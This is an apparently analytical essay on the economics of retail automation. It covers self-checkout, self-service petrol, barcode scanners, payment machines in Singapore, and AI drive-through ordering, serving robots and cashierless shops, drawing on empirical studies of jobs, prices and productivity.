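By August 2024, Walmart, Target, Safeway and Dollar General had all reduced self-checkout at some American stores. Eom and Schneider report that the chains mostly cited customer satisfaction, while Moradi and colleagues report that they often cited theft. In Britain, the chief executive of Morrisons said the supermarket "went a bit too far" with self-checkout, according to The Grocer, though he also said the machines had raised productivity somewhat. Shortly before, the finance chief of Asda, a rival supermarket, had said that Asda would staff its existing tills for longer but keep the same mix of machines and tills.

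Shops are retreating only from the heaviest use of self-checkout. The chain that Andrews studied never used it that heavily. Its head office wanted no more than 17% or 18% of sales to go through self-checkout, because it thought shoppers valued contact with staff. Santiago Gallino, a professor at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton that customers will stop coming to a shop that forces them to use self-checkout, especially if they don't get lower prices in return.

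Chains have removed self-checkout machines they had already paid for, which suggests that the last few saved very little, as one would expect of so-so automation. But a retailer's decision is a poor guide to whether the machines benefit society, because the retailer doesn't count the same gains and losses. It bears the whole loss from theft, most of which is somebody else's gain, and that can lead it to use too few machines. As Acemoglu points out, it can also push work onto customers and ignore the cashiers' losses, which can lead it to use too many. Overuse is probably the bigger problem where shoppers have little choice of supermarket.

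### Staffing rules

Some unions and politicians want laws that limit self-checkout or set a minimum number of staff. The Oregon proposal that Hamermesh opposed, a limit of two machines per store, never became law. Long Beach, California, adopted an ordinance in 2025 that requires large grocery stores and pharmacies to have at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines and limits customers using the machines to 15 items.

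The wage saving depends heavily on how many machines each employee watches. At Taylor's speeds, an employee who watches four machines spends just under a minute of paid time on each purchase. With three machines it is 1.3 minutes, barely less than the 1.4 minutes an express cashier takes. With two it is 1.9 minutes, and the shop would do better to put that employee at a till. A rule like Long Beach's therefore removes most of the wage saving without banning the machines, while a limit of two machines per store would have removed all of it wherever somebody had to watch them.

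The best argument for requiring a minimum ratio of staff to self-checkout machines is that shops ignore some of the harm caused by thin staffing. Customers wait while one employee runs between machines, and that employee takes the abuse when they get angry. A minimum ratio makes the shop pay for staff who can reduce these problems. Supporters of staffing rules also often mention theft, but this is a weaker reason. The shop already bears that loss, so it will hire any employee who prevents more theft than he or she costs. A law adds only employees who cost more than the theft they prevent, which may still be worthwhile if they make the work safer.

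Opponents can point out that a shop may respond by switching the machines off. If it then opens more tills, cashiers gain hours and customers lose only the privacy of self-checkout and the option to use it. If it doesn't, customers wait longer, and Taylor's results suggest that even a small loss of capacity at busy times would do considerable harm. Any extra wages will also raise prices somewhat, as they did at McDonald's. Nobody seems to have measured how shops respond to such a rule, so the size of each effect is a guess.

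Another approach is to protect workers instead of regulating machines, as the contract at Andrews's chain did. The shops could install any number of machines as long as no current employee lost a job because of them. This spares cashiers the sudden loss of income that makes displacement so harmful, and it costs the employer little where turnover is already high. It doesn't save customers time or help teenagers who would otherwise have been hired as cashiers.

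## Self-service petrol stations

Nobody seems to have measured whether self-checkout makes groceries cheaper, but economists have studied both jobs and prices at petrol stations, where customers also took over employees' work. Self-service petrol dates to a Los Angeles station in 1947. The share of American stations offering it rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% in 1992. New Jersey is now the only state that bans it. The ban was still in force in July 2026, when Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blamed it for keeping out Buc-ee’s, a Texas chain of travel stops.

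### Fewer attendants, more shop staff

Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used US Census of Retail Trade data for 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, covering about a third of American stations in each year. The census records a station's total staff, its pumps and the gallons it sold with full service and self-service, but not how many of the staff were attendants. Basker and colleagues therefore estimated how many extra people a station employed for each extra gallon of full-service or self-service petrol. They controlled for shops, repair bays and anything about a station that stayed constant.

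The preferred estimate is that a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants for full service and three for self-service, a reduction of about a quarter. Other versions of the analysis give reductions from 17% to 52%, so the evidence that self-service needed fewer attendants is much stronger than the evidence on how many fewer. Owners who switched may also have been cutting staff for other reasons.

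Total employment at petrol outlets still rose, from 721,000 people in 1977 to 817,000 in 1992, even though the number of outlets fell by 15%. Stations grew, stayed open longer and replaced repair bays with convenience stores. Self-service probably helped these stores spread. Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, found that they spread more slowly at stations in New Jersey and Oregon, the two states that kept their self-service bans.

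The new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. In a household survey, the share of station workers who were attendants fell from 46% in 1979 to 27% in 1992. Applied to the census totals, those shares imply roughly 100,000 fewer attendants. Grocers would otherwise have sold some of the snacks and cigarettes that stations began to sell, so some of the new station jobs may have replaced jobs at grocers.

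Stations also moved further towards self-service where the minimum wage was higher. A 10% higher minimum wage was associated with an increase of about 4.6 percentage points in the self-service share of a station's pumps (95% interval 0.5 to 8.7). Ashenfelter and Jurajda found no such link for touch screens at McDonald's. The petrol result depends on relatively few places, because only 12 states and Washington, DC, had a minimum wage different from the federal one in any of the four census years.

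### Why measured productivity rises too much

Labour productivity counts only paid hours, so it can rise when work moves to customers even if nobody does any less. Suppose each attendant at the 700,000-gallon station works 34 hours a week, and each driver buys 10.5 gallons at a time, which are the averages Basker and colleagues use. The station then serves about 66,700 cars a year. If self-service costs each driver one extra minute of work, the results are:

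| | Full service | Self-service |
|---|---|---|
| Attendants' hours per year | 7,072 | 5,304 |
| Drivers' extra hours per year | 0 | 1,111 |
| Gallons per paid hour | 99 | 132 |
| Gallons per hour of all work | 99 | 109 |

Measured productivity rises by a third, but output per hour of all work, including drivers' unpaid work, rises by only 10%. If the extra work took each driver 1.6 minutes, this 10% gain would disappear.

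Self-service probably brings some real gain, because attendants spend much of the day waiting for cars, while drivers work only when they have a car to fill. Basker and colleagues calculate that the average pump was in use for less than three hours a day.

The paper's correction assumes that customers do all the work that attendants no longer do. At stations with no shop or repair bay, measured output per employee was 7.5% above the corrected figure in 1977 and 20% above it in 1992. Measured productivity therefore grew about 12% more than corrected productivity over those 15 years, or 0.7% a year. The true bias is probably smaller, because the correction doesn't count customers' saved waiting time as a gain.

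Self-service petrol is cheaper, so counting sales in dollars instead of gallons removes part of the bias. But the price difference was about 7%, compared with a difference of about 30% in output per attendant.

### Prices in Seoul

In *Three Essays on Retail Price Competition* (2018), Taehwan Kim studied South Korea's later move to self-service using 175,940 weekly prices covering every station in Seoul from May 2010 to December 2015. Self-service stations charged about 5% less than full-service ones, after allowing for brand, nearby competitors and each station's fixed characteristics.

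That 5% is the price difference between self-service and full-service stations, which can grow without self-service prices falling. The published version, *Changing Market Structure and Evolving Ways to Compete* (Kim, 2022), reports that the difference grew from 2% in early 2010 to 8% by 2015. Stations that kept their attendants increasingly targeted customers who cared less about price, and some added free coffee, car washes or a nail salon. Part of the 5% is therefore a higher price for people who stayed with full service.

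American stations seem to have done something similar. Basker and colleagues put the 1982 surcharge for full service at about 11 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars, but their estimate of the wage saving at a station with both full-service and self-service pumps works out at only 1.8 cents.

Kim also found that prices were about 0.5% lower for each additional self-service station within a mile, while additional full-service stations made no clear difference. This result is less certain because self-service owners choose where to open, and because the effect within half a mile is no longer statistically significant once Kim accounts for the growing gap between the two formats.

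Full-service stations with more self-service neighbours were also more likely to close. Over the whole period, 122 full-service stations in Seoul closed permanently and 65 converted to self-service, so some of the attendants who lost work were probably employed at stations that never installed a self-service pump.

### Oregon's partial repeal

Oregon offers a better test because a law, not each owner, determined where stations could switch to self-service. From January 2018, stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people could offer self-service at any hour. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo, 2023) compared prices there with prices in more populous counties, using daily station-level reports from 2016 to 2019. Petrol prices in the small counties fell by 4.4 cents a gallon relative to the others. A household with three drivers, each using the national average of 656 gallons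 a year, would save about $87 a year.

The full effect of self-service could be larger than Melo's estimate. According to Convenience Store News' *Oregon Lifts Ban on Self-Service Gas* (2023), small counties had already been able to offer it between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. since 2016, so Melo's "before" prices may include some of the saving. The estimate could also be too high if wages or rents rose faster in the larger counties after 2018, because the resulting price difference would be counted as an effect of the repeal.

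Johnson and Romeo's older estimate is similar in cents. They found that the bans in Oregon and New Jersey raised retail margins (the difference between what stations pay for petrol and what they charge) by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. *Fill'er Up* (Scott, 2007) defends the bans and suggests they can bring benefits without raising prices. Fortune (2023) reports that petrol is cheaper in New Jersey than in New York or Pennsylvania, but pump prices include state taxes, so margins are a better guide to what attendants cost drivers.

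### Dutch stations without staff

Dutch drivers already pumped their own petrol when stations began to automate, so automation removed the cashier. Customers at an automated station can pay only by card at the pump. In *The Impact of Process Innovation on Prices*, Soetevent and Bružikas (2018) used fuel-card records for leased cars to collect 5.3 million prices from 2,934 stations between October 2005 and December 2013. They matched 191 stations that automated with similar ones that did not, and compared prices for about six months on either side of the change.

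Prices at the automated stations fell by 1.7% to 3.2%, almost entirely in the first week, and stayed down. Rivals within one kilometre cut their prices by 0.27% on average, and those within two kilometres by 0.19%. The evidence is stronger for the cut at the automated stations than for the cuts by rivals. An earlier version of the paper, Soetevent and Bružikas (2017), used data ending in April 2011 and found a smaller cut of 1.0% to 2.1% at the automated stations and no significant effect on rivals.

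The stations that automated each sold about 1.5 million litres a year. If they cut the price of all their fuel by the same amount, they gave up between €32,000 and €61,000 a year before tax. Staffing a till for 14 hours a day at a hypothetical €12 an hour would cost about €61,000 a year, so customers may have received from half to all of the saving.

Some of the price cut may not be pass-through. Small shops often closed when a station automated, and a station with no shop and no staff to help may have to charge less to keep its customers. In 2010–2013 the price cut was somewhat larger at stations that had a shop before automating, although the difference was not statistically significant.

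### Drivers' time and attendants' pay

Self-service petrol adds little time compared with self-checkout, where customers are much slower than cashiers, because drivers have to stop at the pump even when an attendant fills the tank. The main drawback is the effort, such as getting out of the car in the rain. Oregon's price cut saved drivers 46 cents on a 10.5-gallon purchase, which is the value of 1.8 minutes at $15 an hour. Most drivers probably benefited overall, though not those who find it hard to use a pump.

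Suppose the 700,000-gallon station pays its attendants $15 an hour and makes the same 4.4-cent price cut. Its customers save $30,800 a year but give up time worth $16,700, at one minute per visit. The fourth attendant loses $26,500 in pay. Customers and the owner together gain $9,900, which is the wage saving minus the value of the drivers' time, before the cost of any new equipment. If the attendant finds other work, society still gains unless the new job pays at least 37% less. In the earlier example of a shop with self-checkout, a 5% pay cut was enough to cancel the gain.

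This owner gives away slightly more than the wages saved, which few owners would do for long. Stations in rural Oregon probably saved more per gallon than the American average, because attendants at quiet stations spend more of their time waiting. Melo's result is therefore consistent with customers getting most of the saving, but it can't show the exact share.

No study seems to have followed Oregon's attendants after 2018. Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024) reports that employers had 200 vacancies for attendants in 2017 and 596 in 2022, and that they described 93% of the 2022 vacancies as difficult to fill. An attendant who lost a job could probably have found another one like it. But one attendant in the article had spent the previous six years recycling cans. For a worker with so few alternatives, a job that employers struggle to fill can still be much better than the next best option.

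### Why petrol savings reach customers

Petrol is close to an ideal product for passing savings on to customers, because one station's fuel is much like another's and drivers can read the price from the road. In South Korea they can also look up every station's prices on a public website. A station that cuts its price by 3% can expect customers to notice, and nearby stations may lose business if they don't match the cut.

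New firms helped too. Tango, which opened the first unstaffed Dutch station in 2000, promised to pass its savings on to customers as a discount. Some laws keep such firms out. Soetevent and Bružikas report that four Spanish regions required at least one employee at each station after employers, unions and consumer groups raised concerns about safety, jobs and access for disabled people. The employers may also have wanted protection from cheaper rivals.

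Even petrol stations don't always pass all of a saving on to customers. Germany cut value-added tax from 19% to 16% in 2020, which would have taken about 3.2 cents off a €1.28 litre if passed on in full. *Are temporary value-added tax reductions passed on to consumers* (2020) reports that German petrol prices stayed the same while French ones rose by about 2 cents. If German prices would otherwise have followed the French ones, drivers received roughly 60% of the tax cut. The share may also vary from place to place, because drivers differ in how willing they are to look for a better price. Nishida and Remer (2018), in *The Determinants And Consequences Of Search Cost Heterogeneity*, found that search costs vary widely between American local markets and are closely related to household income.

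Supermarkets meet these conditions only in part. Many compete hard for the weekly shop, but few customers can compare thousands of prices. The hypothetical shop's saving of 0.5% comes to two cents on a $4 item, which hardly anyone would notice. Shops also tend to charge the same at staffed and self-service tills, so customers who do their own scanning get no more of the saving than those who don't. (Convenience Store News reports that Oregon's 2023 law, which extended self-service petrol across the state, requires stations to charge the same price at staffed and self-service pumps.) Competition may still lower the prices that shoppers remember, such as the price of milk, but the petrol studies are weak evidence that self-checkout lowers the whole bill.

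Restaurants are probably further from the ideal. Their menus are easy to read, but their burgers differ, and people also choose by taste and distance. Restaurant owners therefore have less reason than petrol station owners to pass savings on to customers. That would fit the nearly equal Big Mac prices at McDonald's restaurants with and without touch screens.

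## Barcode scanners and automated payment at staffed tills

Self-service petrol and self-checkout give an employee's task to the customer. Barcode scanners kept cashiers at the till and made their work quicker, because they no longer had to type in each price. A supermarket group in Singapore later moved payment to a machine, while its cashiers continued to scan.

### What early scanners saved

A supermarket in Troy, Ohio, began scanning groceries in June 1974, and more than 10,000 American supermarkets had scanners by the end of 1984. Shops bought scanners mainly to save labour, but few checked whether the scanners did so. *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (Basker, 2012) matches a trade association's list of installations to census records of each store's sales and payroll in 1972, 1977 and 1982. It measures labour productivity as sales per dollar of payroll.

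Basker's preferred estimate is that scanners raised store productivity by 4.5%. It compares stores that installed scanners by the end of 1982 with stores that installed them in 1983 or 1984, and shows no clear rise the year before installation. Comparing stores with scanners to all other grocery stores gives a figure of about 16%, but most of that is selection, because the adopting stores were already about 10% more productive the year before the scanners arrived.

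| Outcome at stores with scanners | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per dollar of payroll | +4.5% | +2.9% to +6.2% |
| Sales | −1.0% | −5.9% to +4.0% |
| Payroll | −5.3% | −10.4% to −0.3% |
| Number of employees | +3.0% | −2.0% to +8.0% |
| Payroll per employee | −5.5% | −9.6% to −1.3% |

The intervals are calculated from Basker's standard errors. Sales did not clearly change, so the gain seems to have come from a smaller payroll. Stores kept about as many people but paid less per person, because workers either worked fewer hours or earned less per hour. The census did not record hours, so we can't tell which.

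Scanners saved an average store about $36,500 a year in 1982 dollars, or 0.4% of its sales. A scanning system for a store of that size cost roughly $300,000, so it would have taken about eight years to pay for itself even before maintenance costs, and some stores replaced their scanners much sooner than that. Basker concludes that the early scanners were probably not worth buying. An economist in 1982 could fairly have called them so-so automation.

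### Gains that came later

Scanners saved little at first partly because many products had no barcode, and cashiers had to enter those by hand. Packaged goods generally got barcodes before fresh food. A store with half its sales in packaged goods gained 1.4% in productivity, while one with 70% gained 5.7%. About 2,000 manufacturers had signed up to print barcodes in 1974, and nearly 13,000 had by the end of 1984.

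Each new barcode helped every store that had a scanner. By Basker's estimates, one more barcoded product was worth about $17 a year to a store that sold 10,000 products. (Basker gives $28, apparently by dividing by the 6,000 products that already had barcodes instead of all 10,000.) If 10,000 stores stocked the product, together they gained $170,000 a year, none of which went directly to the manufacturer that printed the barcode.

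Scanners also let shops stop putting a price sticker on every item, but only half of stores had done so by 1989. Shoppers objected, some states required the stickers, and employers had agreed to keep most of them if unions did not block scanners. The president of a Michigan chain estimated in 1986 that dropping the stickers would save about $25,000 per store a year, which would have increased the saving from scanners by more than half. *The Magnitude of Menu Costs* (Levy, Bergen and colleagues, 1997) found that changing prices still cost five supermarket chains 0.7% of their sales.

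The least expected benefit was stock control. A scanner records every item sold, so a computer can work out what is left on the shelf and order more. *Bar Codes Lead to Frequent Deliveries and Superstores* (Holmes, 1999) uses a theoretical model to argue that this technology makes frequent deliveries more worthwhile and favours larger stores. American supermarkets did grow, and the number of products in a typical one more than doubled between 1980 and 2004.

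The evidence for these later gains is uneven. Basker used store records to measure the benefit of having more packaged goods, but calls the link between scanners and wider product ranges circumstantial. Supermarkets might have grown anyway, for instance because more shoppers had cars. Nobody seems to have estimated how much of the productivity growth since the 1980s came from scanners.

Basker's first study could not have measured these gains. Its data stop in 1982, and by the end of 1984 every store in the comparison group had scanners too. It also follows existing stores, but another study Basker cites found that nearly all the productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s came from new stores opening and old ones closing. If scanners helped chains build bigger stores, a comparison of existing stores would miss that benefit even with more years of data.

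An early estimate can therefore understate what a technology will eventually do. But this is little reason to expect any particular machine to improve, because people remember scanners because they succeeded, and many other machines with poor early results never improved. Scanners also gave managers a record of each sale that they hadn't had before and could use well beyond the till. Self-checkout adds much less to that record, and shops have had since 1986 to reorganise around the machines.

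### Grocery prices

Basker (2015), in *Change at the Checkout*, estimates that scanners lowered grocery prices by at least 1.4% in their first decade. That saved customers at least 84 cents on $60 of groceries, with no extra work on their part. Levy (2014), in *Discussion of "Change at the Checkout"*, describes the method used in a 2013 draft of the paper. The draft used quarterly city-average prices for 15 groceries to compare places where stores adopted scanners early with places where they adopted them late, and it used three non-grocery products as a check.

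The price fall looks too large to match the earlier estimate of labour savings, though Basker considers the two consistent. A store with $9 million in annual sales gives up about $125,000 a year if it cuts prices by 1.4%, more than three times what the average store saved on payroll. Some of the difference could come from dropping price stickers, since prices fell more in states with fewer restrictions on doing so. Levy suggests that stores without scanners may also have cut prices to keep their customers, in which case shoppers gained partly at the expense of those stores' profits.

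The estimate could also be too high. Levy points out that the price collectors looked for the cheapest version of each product and specified a brand for only two products. If quality fell over time, that may explain some of the fall in price.

If stores with scanners did cut prices, the 4.5% productivity figure is too low, because selling the same goods for less lowers sales per dollar of payroll. If they cut prices by 1.4% and other stores did not, the true gain was nearer 6%.

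### The Singapore payment experiment

Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, studied a Singapore supermarket group that wanted to attract more local cashiers after the government restricted the hiring of foreign workers. At its new "scan-only" tills, a cashier scans and packs the goods, and the customer then pays at a separate machine. Four of the group's 44 outlets temporarily had both scan-only and conventional tills.

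A simple comparison of the tills could mislead, because managers might put their fastest cashiers at the new ones or open them mainly at busy times, when everybody hurries. Gong and Png therefore had managers move cashiers between tills every day for 38 days. They could then compare each cashier's own speed at the two kinds of till, allowing for the hour and the day of the week. The data cover 38 cashiers and about 152,000 purchases.

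Cashiers scanned 10.9% faster when they did not have to take payment, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 17%. Without adjusting for who was working, the estimate is 14% if it allows for differences between outlets and 6% if it doesn't, which shows why the rotation was useful.

The cashiers rotated between tills, but customers chose their own. About 68% of customers at scan-only tills paid in cash, compared with 77% at ordinary tills, so the two groups differed. If slower customers avoided the payment machines, cashiers there would have seemed faster without working any differently. But adjusting for what people bought and how they paid raises the estimate slightly, to 12%.

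Gong and Png think effort spent on scanning makes collecting payment harder, and vice versa. They estimate that at ordinary tills, a cashier who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment. To separate this from the effect of busy periods, when cashiers rush both tasks, they used purchases of prepacked vegetables, which are quick to scan. This works only if people who buy more of these vegetables don't pay more slowly for some other reason. The interval around the estimate is also wide, from 0.07% to 1.25%, so the evidence for the speed-up is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

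At an ordinary till, scanning took about 32 seconds per purchase and payment took about 7.6. The payment machine saved the cashier those 7.6 seconds, and faster scanning saved another 3.5. Nearly a third of the time saved therefore came from scanning, which people still did, and an estimate based only on the automated task would have missed that part.

Gong and Png argue that this effect raises the demand for labour across the economy and so works against displacement. Within a supermarket it probably lowers that demand, because people don't buy much more food when the cashier scans faster. If the number of purchases stays the same, removing payment from the cashier's job cuts the cashier's time by 19%, and faster scanning increases the cut to 28%. A business that turns customers away because its staff are too slow could use the extra speed to serve more people.

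In the experiment, cashiers at scan-only tills served about as many customers per shift but spent 103 minutes at the till instead of 128. They spent the time saved on other work, which could include packing bags or filling shelves.

The group later converted all its outlets. Gong and Png calculate that the machines would pay for themselves in 4.3 years, assuming that a 21% rise in customers served per hour lets the group employ 21% fewer cashiers. But if each cashier serves 21% more customers, the group can serve the same number of customers with only 17% fewer cashiers. The payback period would then be more than five and a half years, excluding repairs.

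Neither figure includes customers' time. Faster scanning saves customers 3.5 seconds too, but if paying at the machine takes them over 14.5 seconds longer than paying a cashier, they lose more time overall than cashiers save, unless queues also get shorter. Gong and Png did not measure this, although they say in an earlier version of the paper (Gong and Png, 2022) that managers should count any mental effort they shift to customers. The potential loss is still much smaller than at self-checkout, where Taylor's timings suggest that customers spend 2.4 more minutes at the till.

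### Whether cashiers' pay rose

There is no evidence that cashiers' pay rose in either case. Payroll per employee fell in the American stores with scanners, and Basker used a household survey to check whether hourly wages had fallen. From 1979 to 1982, real hourly wages fell by 9.3% in food stores, compared with 7.3% in clothes shops and general stores, which adopted scanners later. From 1983 to 1989, they fell by 16% in food stores and by 4% to 6% in the other two.

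Scanners probably explain little of the gap in the later period. Fewer than half of food stores had them. Even if those stores employed two thirds of the industry's workers, scanners would have had to cut hourly wages there by at least 15% to account for the whole difference. The share of workers with a high-school education also fell more in food stores, which would lower average pay with or without scanners. According to another study that Basker cites, scanners may have limited the fall in grocery wages.

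Scanning made the job easier to learn and do, but it also made cashiers easier to replace. They had less need to remember which goods customers could buy with food stamps, or which magazines Pennsylvania taxed.

In Singapore, cashiers earned a monthly wage and an annual bonus that depended on the whole group's profit, so scanning faster did not directly raise anyone's pay, but they liked the job better with the new tills. Ong and Png (2021), in *Automation, Deskilling, and Labor Supply*, found that cashiers valued the change at 4.1% of their wages and were willing to supply 11% more labour. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* puts the value at 1.5% to 7.3% of wages, based on choices between hypothetical jobs, and reports that cashiers' heart rates were 3.5% lower at the new tills.

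A rough calculation suggests how the group and its cashiers would share the gains. The average cashier earned about 25,000 Singapore dollars a year, so better working conditions worth 4.1% of pay come to about $1,000 a year for each cashier. Gong and Png do not report how many cashiers the group employed after the conversion, but if it employed 17% fewer and the machines lasted ten years, it would save about $600,000 a year after paying for machines and floor space. The 390 or so remaining cashiers would gain about $400,000 a year in total from the better conditions, while about 80 people would lose their jobs or never be hired.

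Making a job more pleasant can also hold wages down, because employers find it easier to fill. MIT Sloan reports that when automation removed the more expert tasks from a job, wages tended to fall as more people moved into it, as happened to taxi drivers after satellite navigation. Gong and Png regard taking payment as the more skilled part of a cashier's work, so automating it could put the same pressure on cashiers' wages. The Singapore group had little reason to cut wages at first, since it was struggling to attract local staff.

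## AI in restaurants and shops

The payment machines in Singapore did not need AI, because reading cards and counting cash are easy to automate. Restaurants and shops now use AI for much harder tasks, such as following a drive-through customer who changes an order halfway through or identifying which yoghurt a shopper has picked up. Better machines might avoid the main faults of self-checkout, where customers do the work slowly and an employee still has to stand by.

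| Technology | Task it takes over | Is it AI? | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-through voice systems | Taking orders over the speaker | Yes, it interprets speech and replies | Step in when it fails, hand over food |
| Serving robots | Carrying food and dirty dishes | Partly, mainly to find a route | Load the robot and often unload it |
| Cashierless shops | Scanning and taking payment | Yes, it identifies goods from camera images | Stock the shelves |
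| Electronic shelf labels | Replacing paper price tickets | No, but AI can choose the prices they show | Stock the shelves, set pricing policy |

### Voice systems at drive-throughs

By October 2026, voice systems were taking orders at more than 890 Taco Bell drive-throughs (PYMNTS, *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less*, 2026) and nearly 500 branches of the chicken chain Bojangles (QSR Web, *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders*, 2026). McDonald's ended a trial with IBM in 2024, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company now works with Google and will start installing a new system in its American restaurants in 2027. Chick-fil-A's chief executive has ruled out the technology, preferring to have people take orders (Betz, Fox Business, 2026).

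Bojangles reports a 98% success rate for its voice AI. Outside tests at other chains show weaker results. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study*, mystery shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's branches that reportedly used voice AI. The AI took the whole order in 77 visits (64%), part of the order in 15, and none of it in 28.

The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* cites mystery-shopper tests in which employees stepped in on 3% of AI orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) quotes the trade magazine QSR, which found that AI at the same three chains completed 40% of orders without an employee's help, double the share a year earlier but lower than the mystery-shopper tests imply. Both sets of figures may come from the same visits, in which case QSR must be counting smaller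 kinds of help.

These rates strongly affect staffing. At a drive-through with 40 cars an hour, a 30% rate means an interruption about every five minutes, so one employee has to keep the headset on and can't get far into any other task. At 3%, interruptions come about every 50 minutes.

Voice AI appears to be improving quickly. Intouch Insight's accuracy rates imply that shoppers received the right order on 109 of 120 visits in 2026, up from 99 of 120 in 2025, although both totals probably include visits when a person took the order. With so few visits, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from roughly zero to 17 percentage points. There is stronger evidence that voice AI suggests extra items more often than staff do. Shoppers heard such a suggestion on 79% of visits, 20 percentage points more than at the same brands in the main study. Even allowing for the small sample, the gap is probably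 at least 10 points. The published results don't show how often customers accepted.

Customers do no extra work when the system understands them, since they would also say their order aloud to an employee. But nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order, and one who asked for chilli instead of fries received and paid for both. The average visit took 5 minutes 14 seconds at branches with AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same brands in the main study.

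McDonald's expects its drive-through AI to free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). At $15 an hour, that labour is worth $39,000 a year. If a drive-through opens 18 hours a day, 50 hours is about 40% of its opening time, so McDonald's does not expect to save the equivalent of one order-taker on duty throughout opening hours. Across roughly 14,000 American restaurants, the savings would total 700,000 hours a week, or 17,500 full-time jobs if owners cut all those hours.

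Owners might instead use the time to serve customers faster. McDonald's aims to raise gross annual cash flow by about $100,000 per American restaurant, from this system and savings on supplies and marketing combined. If the company expects franchise owners to receive that much, it presumably doesn't expect competition to turn all of the savings into lower prices.

Some of the gain may go to the workers who remain. An executive at Taco Bell's parent company says that voice AI makes the job easier and helps it keep staff, and the supplier reports early signs of lower turnover. Neither gives a figure, and both benefit if the claim is believed. The claim is plausible, since the Singapore cashiers also preferred their jobs without one of the tasks. Burger King is testing a different use of AI, in which employees still take the orders but a headset assistant monitors them for friendly phrases and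 reports to managers.

### Serving robots in South Korea

Serving robots are still rare, even in South Korea, where kiosks are common. In a 2023 survey, 0.2% of restaurants had a robot and 6.3% intended to get one, according to Cho Hyuk-jin (조혁진), who cites the survey in *외식업의 서비스 로봇 도입과 일터의 변화* ("Service robots in restaurants and the changing workplace"), published by the Korea Labor Institute in February 2026.

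Cho Hyuk-jin interviewed restaurant owners, serving staff and people who make or sell the robots. One owner had cut the serving staff from six to one and rented six robots, along with ordering tablets. The six servers had cost about 19 million won a month, and the owner reported saving about 12 million. Five servers' wages come to 15.8 million, so the machines presumably cost around 3.8 million, which makes them much better than so-so automation for this owner.

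Staff estimated that each robot does about half of a server's job. By that estimate, the six robots did the work of three of the five servers, and the tablets, the customers and the remaining server did the rest.

One supplier advertises a robot for 9,645 won a day, or about 290,000 won a month. Half the cost of a server at this restaurant was nearly 1.6 million won a month. Robots are less common than these savings might suggest because they need wide, level aisles, and some owners have to remove tables to make room. Robots also can't wash dishes when the dining room is quiet. Most Korean restaurants have only one or two employees, so their owners can't easily cut half a job.

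Like self-checkout, serving robots push some of the work onto customers, who usually have to lift the food onto the table themselves. One owner uses robots in a pizza and pasta restaurant but won't use them in a second restaurant that sells hot beef-rib soup, because compensation for a single burn could exceed what the robot saves in wages. Some expensive restaurants avoid the problem by having the robot stop at a set point and a waiter carry the food from there. In barbecue restaurants, where staff grill the meat at the table, a robot that fetches the meat gives them more time to grill and replaces hardly anyone.

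Restaurant robots can make work physically easier or harder, depending on what they do. Those that bring food reduce heavy carrying, but a worker at a buffet found that dish-collecting robots made the job harder. Staff used to sort dishes onto a trolley as they went. Now customers pile them into a large basket on the robot, and someone has to lift the basket off. The worker compared the robot to a colleague who needs a lot of looking after. *Co-Working with Machines* (Rosen Research Review, 2026) reports, from interviews with 42 American restaurant workers, that robots eased physical strain but also caused frustration and fear of losing work.

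In an introduction to the institute's articles, Park Sumin (박수민, 2026) reports that cooking robots in school kitchens took over dangerous movements and made the work less intense. But workers in both restaurants and schools had little say in how the work would be divided between them and the robots.

These interviews explain how jobs change but can't show how many disappear. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) address that question in *Service Robots and Workforce Transformation*, using operating data and customer reviews from 3,636 restaurants. They argue that robots may reduce the number of part-time jobs while helping the part-timers who stay, which would make the gains unequal even within one low-paid group. Their summary reports uneven effects on labour costs and the mix of staff but doesn't give the size of those effects, so it offers little basis for a forecast. As with kiosks, restaurants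 that adopt robots may also differ from those that don't, which could bias the results.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* deals with selection better by using regional differences in robot subsidies, which individual Japanese nursing homes did not choose. It finds that robots increased the employment of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. But nursing homes that struggle to keep staff may respond very differently from restaurants.

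### Shops without cashiers

Amazon's Just Walk Out system comes close to the efficient checkout that Acemoglu thought might be 10 or 15 years away. A shopper scans a card or phone on the way in, takes things off the shelves and leaves. Cameras and weight sensors record what the shopper took, and Amazon charges for it. Nobody scans the items, so customers don't do the cashier's work and can't underpay by ringing up shrimp as bananas.

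Camera-based checkout has still not succeeded in supermarkets. Amazon put the system in 47 of its Fresh grocery stores, then replaced it in most of them with trolleys on which customers scan their own shopping, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*. Customers then had to do much of the unpaid work that the cameras had removed. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops, saying it had not found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". In Britain, Tesco added staffed checkouts to a shop that had opened without any, and a retail technology editor told Which? that the system is still too expensive for supermarkets (*Unexpected item in bagging area*).

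The technology has done better elsewhere. More than 360 sites owned by other firms use it, and American Banker's *Amazon changes course on its checkout-free tech* lists sports venues and hospitals among the buyers. Amazon reports that waits at one hospital cafeteria fell from 25 minutes to 3. If customers' time and cashiers' wages are both valued at $15 an hour, the 22 minutes saved are worth $5.50 to each customer, while the 1.4 minutes an express cashier spends on a purchase cost 35 cents. Amazon probably chose its best example, but saving even five minutes would be worth $1.25. Customers at a supermarket with short queues have little waiting time to save, so the cameras have to cover their cost mostly by reducing cashiers' wages. The same AI can therefore be so-so in a supermarket but very useful where queues are long, such as in a stadium at half-time.

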